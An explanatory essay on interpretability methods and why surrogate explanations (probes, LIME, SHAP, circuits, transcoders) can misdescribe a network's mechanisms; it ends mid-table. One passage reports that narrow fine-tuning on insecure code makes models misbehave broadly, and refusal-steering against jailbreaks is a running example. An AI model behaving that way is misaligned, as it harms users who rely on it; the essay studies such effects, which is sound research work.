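# Whether interpretability can reveal the causal mechanisms of large neural networks, and why simplified models of them can miss emergent behaviour

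## Causal claims, surrogates and emergence: the ideas needed

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the causal processes inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) connects the field to the concept of a mechanism in philosophy of science, a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. Such explanations are useful because someone who knows which parts produce a behaviour also knows where to intervene to change it.

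Researchers rarely explain a large network itself. Instead, they explain a surrogate, which is something simpler that stands in for the network. It might be a straight-line fit around one input, a few components cut out from the rest, a dictionary of recurring patterns in the network's internal numbers, or a formula that estimates how a piece of training data affected the network. A surrogate can match its network closely and still work differently inside, and the difference may stay hidden until the network does something new.

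### What a transformer computes

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies over a transformed version of that token's information. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It consists of many small units called neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The numbers these parts compute for a particular text are called activations. The weights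 are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one text to the next.

Attention and MLP layers do not overwrite the vector they read. They add to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write it as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $a^{(k)}$ and $m^{(k)}$ are what attention and the MLP add at layer $k$. After the last layer the model rescales the total into a vector $z$, takes the dot product of $z$ with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question this gives a tidy result:

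$$\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}) = z \cdot (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}})$$

The model's lean towards "yes" is a linear function of $z$, so if we hold the rescaling fixed, it splits into a sum of terms, one for each attention or MLP output. A researcher can read off how much the MLP in layer 12 contributed directly to "yes". This number doesn't show why that MLP added what it did, which depends on everything the earlier layers had put into the stream.

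In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give a small example of how the parts cooperate. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", even a two-layer transformer can predict "Sally". It does so with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

Anyone who has the weights can carry out every step of this arithmetic exactly, but doing so doesn't explain how the network works. One reason is that neurons, attention heads and individual weights often don't match any role a person would recognise, as Williams and colleagues point out. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading hypothesis for this, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and so spread each concept across many neurons. Another reason is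 that there are too many parts, since people can keep perhaps a handful of interacting parts in mind. When Ameisen and colleagues redescribed a model's computation in clearer units, the diagram for even a short prompt could have millions of connections, and after heavy pruning it often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers build surrogates because nobody can use the exact account as an explanation.

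### A network as a causal model

Claiming that one part of a network causes something requires a causal model. The usual choice is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It lists variables and gives a rule for computing each one from its direct causes and from inputs outside the model.

Networks fit this format with almost no effort. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lays out the correspondence. (The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish; the paper's complaint is that interpretability methods also find explanations in networks with random weights.) The variables $V_i$ are the network's activations, including its output. The outside inputs $U$ are prompts drawn from some distribution $P_U$, such as arithmetic problems or factual questions on one topic. The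 rules are the network's own operations:

$$V_i = f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the activations that feed directly into $V_i$. An intervention, written $do(V_i = v)$, strikes out the rule for one activation, puts the value $v$ in its place and lets the rest of the computation run. In a network this takes a few lines of code. A neuroscientist would give a great deal for the same access to a brain.

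Researchers therefore already have a complete and correct causal model of the network at the level of activations, but they lack a small one. It also follows that the causal model includes both the network and its input distribution. A finding about arithmetic prompts describes the network running on those prompts, and a component's average effect can change when the prompts change, even though the weights stay the same.

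### Association, intervention, counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this particular case, would a different A have led to a different B?). Evidence from one level does not settle questions at the level above. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) works through the three levels using the example of refusal, where a chat model declines harmful requests.

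Suppose a researcher records the activations $h$ at some layer, for prompts the model refused and prompts it complied with, and trains a simple classifier (a probe) to tell the two apart. If the probe succeeds, then $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, where $y$ is whether the model refuses. This shows that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model uses what the probe found. An earlier layer might hold another concept that drives both the activations and the refusals.

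Suppose the researcher changes the activations and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. A popular way to do this is steering, which adds a multiple of some fixed vector to $h$. If refusals rise as the multiple grows, the researcher can claim that intervening here causes a change in refusal under the conditions tested. This is a stronger claim than the probe supports. But the result does not show that this vector is *the* refusal mechanism, since it may blend several concepts and other vectors may work just as well. It also does not show that the same intervention would work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. Joshi and colleagues describe what steering finds as a control handle, which is about as strong a claim as this evidence supports.

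The counterfactual question concerns a single run. Suppose a jailbreak $x_0$ produced activations $h_0$ and the model complied. Which other activations would have made it refuse the same prompt? Pearl's method for such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and recompute the outcome under the same background conditions. A successful answer supports a claim about that run only, not about other prompts.

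Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable in practice, because the standard experiments make the change without a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed. This looks too strong for claims about raw activations. The network is its own structural model and the prompt is known, so a researcher who also fixes the randomness in sampling can rerun the prompt with the new value in place and observe the output. The objection does apply to claims about concepts, which are mostly the ones people care about, such as whether the model would have refused if it had registered the request as dangerous. Nobody has the rules that connect "registered as dangerous" to the other concepts in the network, and overwriting a whole layer's activations changes much more than that one concept.

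In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The estimate is uncertain because they judged the strength of each claim partly by its verb. They counted "encodes" as a strong causal word, for example, but some writers may use it out of habit and mean only that a probe worked.

### What a surrogate is

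*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also supplies a definition of a surrogate broad enough to cover probes, circuits and nearly everything else in the field. Whoever builds one makes three choices:

- which questions about the network it must answer, and how much each one counts (a distribution $\mu$ over questions $q$);
- which forms it may take (a set $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible surrogates);
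- how to score the error between its answer and the network's true answer (a measure $D$).

Write $\mathfrak{C}$ for the network with its input distribution, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ for the true answer to a question and $S_e(q)$ for the answer from surrogate $e$. The surrogate's overall error is then the average

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

and the best surrogate is the one that makes this as small as possible.

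For a linear probe, the questions are purely observational, namely which label goes with given activations. The admissible forms are linear functions, and the error is the rate of wrong labels or a similar measure. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections. Its question is what the network outputs when everything outside the subset is switched off, and its error is the distance between that output and the normal one. Because the two methods address different questions, a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

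The right choices depend on the purpose of the explanation, and no set of them is correct for every purpose. Once they are made, which surrogate scores best is a fact about the network. If even the best score is poor, the admissible forms were too simple for the job. A more awkward problem arises when several incompatible surrogates tie for the best score. The explanation is then not identifiable, meaning that the available evidence is not enough to pick out one explanation, even if harmlessly relabelled versions count as the same. Ties can arise from overdetermination, where a network has several internal pathways that are each sufficient for the same output. More data of the same kind will not break such ties.

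Joshi and colleagues illustrate the point with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not tell them apart, but a magnet will. Similarly, asking more kinds of question about a network can only shrink the set of surrogates that answer them all perfectly, so a researcher who asks fewer may accept surrogates that a fuller test would rule out.

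### Fidelity and mechanistic faithfulness

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate reproduces a network's outputs or activations. Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely its responses to internal changes match the network's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, illustrates the difference with sorting algorithms. Many procedures can put a list in order, and one cannot tell from the sorted list which procedure produced it.

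Ameisen and colleagues measured both properties. They trained a transcoder, a sparse model that learns to reproduce what a network's MLP layers compute, and substituted it for those layers in an 18-layer language model. The resulting replacement model had moderate fidelity, picking the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded prompts where the original was more than 80% confident or got the answer wrong. They then built a second version for each prompt, freezing the original's attention patterns and adding a correction term wherever the transcoder erred. By construction, this version exactly matches every activation and output of the original on its own prompt.

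It matches the original exactly there, but responds differently when someone interferes with it. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes to the activations of both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They compare this to approximating a curve near a point, where the approximation is exact at the point itself and becomes less accurate farther away.

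A full language model used as a stand-in for another can also match its answers without matching their causes. Chlenski and colleagues asked whether an open model can substitute for a closed one, which is a different sense of "surrogate" from the one used so far, though the same measurements apply. They gave eleven models the same yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted one sentence at a time to see how much each deletion changed each model's answer. Between a typical pair of models, the answers shared about 72% of their variance and the effects of the deletions about 45%. Part of that gap arises because the models agree on which answer is right, and it narrows when only questions with the same correct answer are compared. Attention patterns were very similar across open models but predicted almost nothing about which deletions mattered. Deleting a sentence changes the input and not an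 activation, so these figures do not measure mechanistic faithfulness, but they do show that one can infer little about causes from matching answers.

Much of the literature calls both properties "faithfulness". In work on circuits, such as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit is faithful if switching off everything outside it leaves performance on the task unchanged. That test intervenes on the network, but it measures only whether the output is preserved. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection to calling transcoders faithful when their outputs match the original's, because a behavioural test cannot distinguish mechanisms that behave the same way. The paper grants that one common check is better, in which researchers take a feature from the surrogate, manipulate it inside the original network and observe the original's output.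 A surrogate that misdescribes the computation will tend to predict effects that do not appear.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder could reach zero error on its training text and still have learned a different function from the network's, with large errors on unfamiliar inputs. Emergent behaviour matters here because nobody had examples of it when they fitted the surrogate. AI researchers use "emergent" in at least three ways, which describe different events.

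In the best-known sense of the term, a capability is emergent if small models lack it or perform at chance, larger models have it, and simple extrapolation from the small models would not have predicted it. The models being compared are separate networks.

Other researchers use "emergence" for an ability that forms suddenly while a single network trains. Induction heads are the standard example. The 2022 paper *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reported such a shift and called it a phase change. An ability can form suddenly in a model of any size, but researchers will notice only if they monitor the training run closely enough.

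The newest use of "emergent" is for broad behaviour that follows from narrow training. When developers train a finished model further on something specific, such as writing code with security holes, it begins to misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code. The term here refers to how surprisingly far the effect spreads, not to scale or suddenness.

In terms of the causal model, each of these events changes the pair that the surrogate was built to describe. Scaling up replaces the network with a different one. Training changes the network's weights. Narrow training also changes the weights, and the behaviour of interest appears on prompts far from the training examples. The surrogate's good score was measured on the old pair. There is some reason to expect the surrogate to keep working if it captured the mechanism and the mechanism survived the change, but very little if it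 only matched the outputs. This raises the question of when a surrogate that fits a network also identifies the cause of the network's behaviour.

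## Surrogates fitted to inputs and outputs

The simplest surrogates need no access to a network's activations. A researcher changes the input, records what happens to the output, and fits something simple to the results. Because the researcher sets the inputs, this is a real experiment on the network, and it can support causal claims about how the output depends on the input. The trouble starts when a method boils thousands of such results down to one number per input feature. (An input feature is a part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income. It has nothing to do with the features that researchers look for in activations.)

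### A linear fit around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It works on any model that a researcher can query. To explain how a classifier labelled one text $x$, the researcher goes through five steps:

1. Describe the text as a string of ones, $x'$, with a one for each distinct word in it. Changing a one to a zero deletes that word.
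2. Delete random sets of words to make several thousand altered texts. Each has a short description $z'$ and a full version $z$.
3. Run the classifier on every altered text and record its output $f(z)$.
4. Weight each altered text by its nearness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model $g(z') = w_0 + w \cdot z'$ to the recorded outputs, using those weights and at most $K$ words. The coefficients $w$ are the explanation.

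For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and a zero greys out the patch. All five steps serve one objective:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the linear model short. Here it is zero up to $K$ words and infinite beyond that.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limitations of this method. A classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole image, which a list of present and absent patches cannot express. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no good linear fit.

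### Shapley values and gradients

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ input features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

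The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, so people estimate the values from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a base value, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression returns exactly these values under one particular choice of weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen LIME's original weights by rule of thumb.

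Shapley values are unique only once someone has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so its value has to be replaced, for example with a fixed baseline, a draw from the whole dataset, or a draw from cases that share the features still present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the last two give the same Shapley values only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

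Gradient methods need the model's derivatives. The plain gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes as feature $i$ moves slightly away from its current value. Integrated gradients averages that slope along a straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, to $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

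Its scores add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, as Shapley values do. Some other gradient methods modify the derivatives during backpropagation, and a few of these produce maps that hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

### Exclusive-or

Take a network that computes exclusive-or: its output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Someone wants to explain its output at (1,1) against a baseline of (0,0). The outputs are $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 0$. If input 1 arrives first, it lifts the output from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, it drops the output from 1 to 0. So

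$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-1) = 0$$

and input 2 gets the same score. A linear fit to all four points, equally weighted, does no better. The output averages ½ when input 1 is off and ½ when it is on, so the slope is 0 and the best linear model is a flat ½. Yet at (1,1), flipping either input changes the output by 1, which is as large an effect as this network has.

Gradients require values between the corners, and the simplest formula that supplies them is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Along the line from (0,0) to (1,1), its slope in each input falls linearly from $+1$ to $-1$, so integrated gradients also gives 0. The plain gradient at (1,1) is $-1$, which is right because lowering either input raises the output.

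LIME's scores depend on the width of the neighbourhood. If each flip away from (1,1) halves a point's weight, the weights are 1 for (1,1), ½ for each of its neighbours and ¼ for (0,0), and the slopes are $-\tfrac{1}{3}$. As the weight of (0,0) approaches zero, the slopes approach $-1$. The same network at the same input can therefore get any score between 0 and $-1$, depending on a width that most readers of the explanation will never see.

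Shapley values divide the difference $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$ between the inputs. Here that difference is 0 and the two inputs play identical roles, so each correctly gets 0. It is a mistake to read that 0 as "this input has no effect". Researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials made this mistake when they took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured hazard ratio.

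Inclusive or, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1, causes the opposite error. At (1,1) each input's Shapley value is ½, although flipping either one alone changes nothing because the other is enough to keep the output at 1 (overdetermination). Switching off one input at a time works for exclusive-or, but here it gives each input an effect of 0 and doesn't show that the output depends on them together.

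### The impossibility theorems

The cancer-trial example comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, who proved that the problem reaches far beyond small puzzles. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the output and its average over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

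$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions $f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score the method would give $f_j$ on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Now suppose a user wants to know how the model responds when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The theorem makes two assumptions:

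- The feature has room to vary over that interval, and the baseline distribution puts some probability outside it.
- The class of models under consideration is rich enough to include functions that behave in any of the ways in question inside the interval and carry on in straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually qualify.

Then for any rule that decides between two candidate behaviours using only the attribution,

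$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of accepting the first behaviour when that behaviour is true, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of rejecting the first behaviour when the second is true. A coin flip already achieves equality.

The idea behind the proof is short. Consider models that depend on feature $j$ alone. Completeness and linearity then force the attribution to be $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$. Hold $f_j$ fixed inside the interval and bend it outside. The average on the right moves to any value one likes, and the local behaviour stays as it was. So a rising model and a falling model can share an attribution, and two models that behave identically near $x$ can have very different ones. (Exclusive-or is a cousin of this result and not an instance of it, since the theorem deals with inputs that vary continuously.)

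Sarpong and Commey wrongly summarise the paper as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP meets the theorem's requirements, and meeting them makes it uninformative about local behaviour.

A worst-case result may not describe the networks people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether each attribution method could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output depended on that feature at all near a given input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, a smoothed version of the gradient, and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. These networks were tiny by current standards, so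 their exact error rates can't be applied to language models, but the results show that the failures do not require a specially constructed model.

The theorem leaves several ways out. It does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient, which answers correctly when the change in question is small enough. It lapses if the user knows enough about the model, for example that it is linear. And it applies only to someone who looks at the attribution and nothing else. A user who wants to know whether the output changes when a feature moves can move the feature and look. If the model's slope never exceeds $L$ and only effects of at least $\varepsilon$ matter, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with $n$ random queries that raises no false alarms and detects a real effect with probability

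$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Testing ten features jointly, such as ten pixels of a watermark, took roughly 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90%, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. That is only four times the 5,000 used in Ribeiro and colleagues' timing example for a single LIME explanation. The direct approach uses its queries to answer the user's own question, but it needs too many when the question involves many features at once.

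### Tracking the network while missing the target

People also fit surrogates to a model's behaviour across a whole dataset, and a good fit there invites a different mistake. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's outputs and another directly to the costs. The linear surrogate matched 92% of the variance in the network's outputs. As a predictor of actual costs it did badly:

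| Model | Share of variance in actual costs explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

Whatever made the network better than a linear model was in the 8% that the surrogate missed. The gap between the two linear models is harder to explain. If the network had learned the true average cost for each kind of customer, the best linear fit to the network would also be the best linear fit to the costs, and the two linear models would score alike. Either the surrogate copied some of the network's errors, or details of fitting and testing account for the difference. Eshbaugh reports single figures without error bars for this dataset, which makes it hard to tell which.

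In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and tested on the extremes. The surrogate matched about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs in both the middle and the richest tenth, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. Its typical error on real prices was well above the network's in the middle (0.72 against 0.52) but below it in the richest tenth (0.84 against 0.93), because the network itself had become much less accurate there. Nobody could have predicted the reversal in the richest tenth or the poorer match in the poorest from a fidelity score measured on the middle range.

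A surrogate should reproduce the network's mistakes if it is to be a good account of the network. But a surrogate that explains the network's outputs doesn't necessarily explain why the network is accurate.

### Explaining a closed model with an open one

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so outsiders study open models and hope the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from two open families, Llama and Qwen, and two closed families, GPT and Gemini. Measuring a model's lean towards "yes", or a sentence's attribution (the change in that lean when the sentence is deleted), requires only output probabilities, so both measures also work on closed models.

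The 72% agreement on answers and 45% on deletions came from 3,270 questions and about 27,500 deleted sentences. Repeat runs of the same deletions agreed at 91% or better, so measurement noise cannot explain the gap. Deleting single words instead of sentences widened it, with agreement on attributions falling to 17% while agreement on answers stayed at 72%.

Among questions whose correct answer is "yes", the sentence-level gap nearly closed, with typical pairs sharing 50% of the variance in their answers and 43% in their attributions. Among the "no" questions, the figures were 41% and 43%. When the sample was further limited to questions both models answered correctly, attributions agreed more than answers did, at over 50% compared with about 20%. This restriction is somewhat artificial because it removes most of the range over which confidence could vary. Still, the result is in tension with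 the abstract on the ICML conference site, where Chlenski and colleagues call agreement on predictions necessary for carrying an explanation over. Two models can evidently differ in confidence and still rely on the same sentences.

Pairs of open models shared about 90% of the variance in their average attention weights, but those weights accounted for only around 0.2% of the variance in attributions. Even the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, attended to much the same words as the larger Qwen models, yet it was poor at predicting any other model's answers. The final activations may help explain this. Models largely agreed on how far a deletion moved their final vector (84%) but not on how closely the movement lined up with the direction that separates "yes" from "no" (20%), so a deletion that moved two models' vectors by similar amounts could still affect their answers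 differently.

A stand-in model can be reliable in some cases even if its average accuracy is poor. Chlenski and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. It was right on 47% of the remaining questions. Researchers can measure how strongly a sentence supports Qwen's answer without access to GPT-4o, so they can tell in advance which explanations to trust more. The comparison excluded Claude and GPT-5 because they return no log-probabilities, so the results do not cover every closed model.

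### What local explanations are good for

One of LIME's first uses is still the best example of its value. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed its prediction for one post mainly to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to rely on email headers, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed. In this case the question was local (which words drove this prediction?), the answer was surprising, and the training data provided a separate check.

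In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that an explanation is a summary statistic of a function, like the mean of a dataset, and is useful only if people know which question it answers. A counterfactual explanation meets this condition because it gives the closest input that would have changed the prediction, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a fact about other inputs. Saying that an attribution method shows "which features are important" does not meet the condition, because different methods give very different answers and cannot all be measuring the same thing.

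When the question is local, the next thing to report is how well the surrogate fits. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, defend local surrogates on the condition that users state the neighbourhood, report the fit, and check that the result is stable across random seeds and baselines. Their measure of fit is a weighted $R^2$:

$$R^2_{\text{local}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i (f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2}$$

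where $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the outputs of the model and the surrogate on altered input $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\bar{f}$ is the weighted mean of the model's outputs. On exclusive-or this number would have saved the reader. The flat line has an $R^2$ of 0, and the fit with slopes of $-\tfrac{1}{3}$ has 0.2, so both come with a plain warning not to use them. As the weight of (0,0) vanishes the $R^2$ rises to 1 and the slopes become correct for single flips. But that is a linear model with three coefficients passing through three points, which it always can. A high score means something only when there are many more altered inputs than coefficients.

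LIME draws its altered inputs at random, so its explanations can vary between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME several times on the same case takes little effort and shows whether the explanation is stable.

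Such checks also have a mathematical justification. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) counts an explanation as informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be. By this standard, a gradient at a point is uninformative about an arbitrary differentiable function, because the function may curve away immediately beyond that point. The gradient becomes informative if the user knows that the function's slope and curvature are small, or has a guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the point. A good local fit over many samples does not guarantee this, but it is evidence for it.

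Even a perfect explanation of this type describes only which outputs the network gives for which inputs. Sarpong and Commey list as a desirable property of attribution methods that two models computing the same function should receive identical attributions, however they compute it. This property is good for a loan applicant, but it prevents the method from showing which mechanism a model uses. Finding the mechanism requires changing something inside the network.

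## Changing internal activations to find what matters

Researchers change a network's activations mainly through ablation and patching. Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average over many prompts. Patching replaces it with the same component's activation on another prompt. Most of the evidence for claims about circuits comes from these two kinds of experiment.

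### A patching experiment

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, usually completes with "Mary". To find out whether one attention head matters to that answer, a researcher does the following:

1. Write a reference prompt that lacks the detail of interest, here the same sentence with three unrelated names.
2. Run the model on the reference prompt and store the head's output.
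3. Run the model on the original prompt, swapping in the stored output when the computation reaches that head.
4. Let everything after the head run as usual, and compare the result with an undisturbed run.

With $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the reference prompt and $\mathcal{L}$ for some measure of the output, the effect of component $n$ is

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x \mid do(n \leftarrow n(x'))\big) - \mathcal{L}(x)$$

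averaged over many pairs of prompts. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define it this way and rank components by its absolute size.

The answer depends on several choices, including the replacement value. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Replacing the output with its average avoids that problem, but removes only the information that varies across the prompts in the average. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the Mary and John task, in which every sentence repeats a name. An average over those sentences would have preserved the fact that there was a repeat, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, warn that different replacement values uncover different kinds of component.

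Results also depend on the output measure. Wang and colleagues mostly used the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". A head that raises both scores equally has no effect on this measure, even though it makes both names more probable relative to every other word.

Finally, a researcher can run the experiment in the other direction. Instead of damaging a working run, as in the steps above, they start from the reference prompt and restore one component's original value to see if the answer comes back. The two directions can give completely different results, as the section on overdetermination below shows.

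### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues set out to explain the whole path from the names to the answer. On their sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (A later run in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) put the model's accuracy at 79.7%. The scoring may explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" beat "John", even if some other word beat both.)

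Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. This separates the head's direct influence on a later component from its influence through other heads. Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the answer. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it. When the researchers fed names through these heads' weights, the input name was among the top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

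The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Four other heads, active at the end of the sentence, attend to the second "John" and write a signal that turns the name movers away from the first one. That signal mostly carries information about position. Two groups of earlier heads detect the repetition, and altering the position information in their output did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position did less than 8% as much. One of the two groups consists of induction heads, which normally copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence. Here their output indicates a position instead, so a head's role on one kind of text is an unreliable guide to its role on another.

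The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including two heads that lower the right answer's logit. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the logit difference fell by only 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. But they left all the MLPs running, and the model could not do the task without those after the first layer, so the 87% depends on the MLPs as well as the 26 heads.

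Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to correctly predict errors on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They point out that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and they did not fully work out what the heads do on the altered sentences.

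When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by just 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers".

They also compared their circuit with a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the two negative heads. The smaller circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. A researcher who selected circuits by that score alone would have picked the smaller one, which contains less of the mechanism.

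To catch this kind of omission, Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test. Remove the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compare what is left:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

where $F$ is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every $K$. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning. The circuit is good evidence for how the intact model handles these sentences, and poor evidence for what the model would do with parts missing.

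### Overdetermination in numbers

Suppose a model's output is the larger of two heads' outputs, and both heads equal 1.

| Intervention | Head A | Head B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

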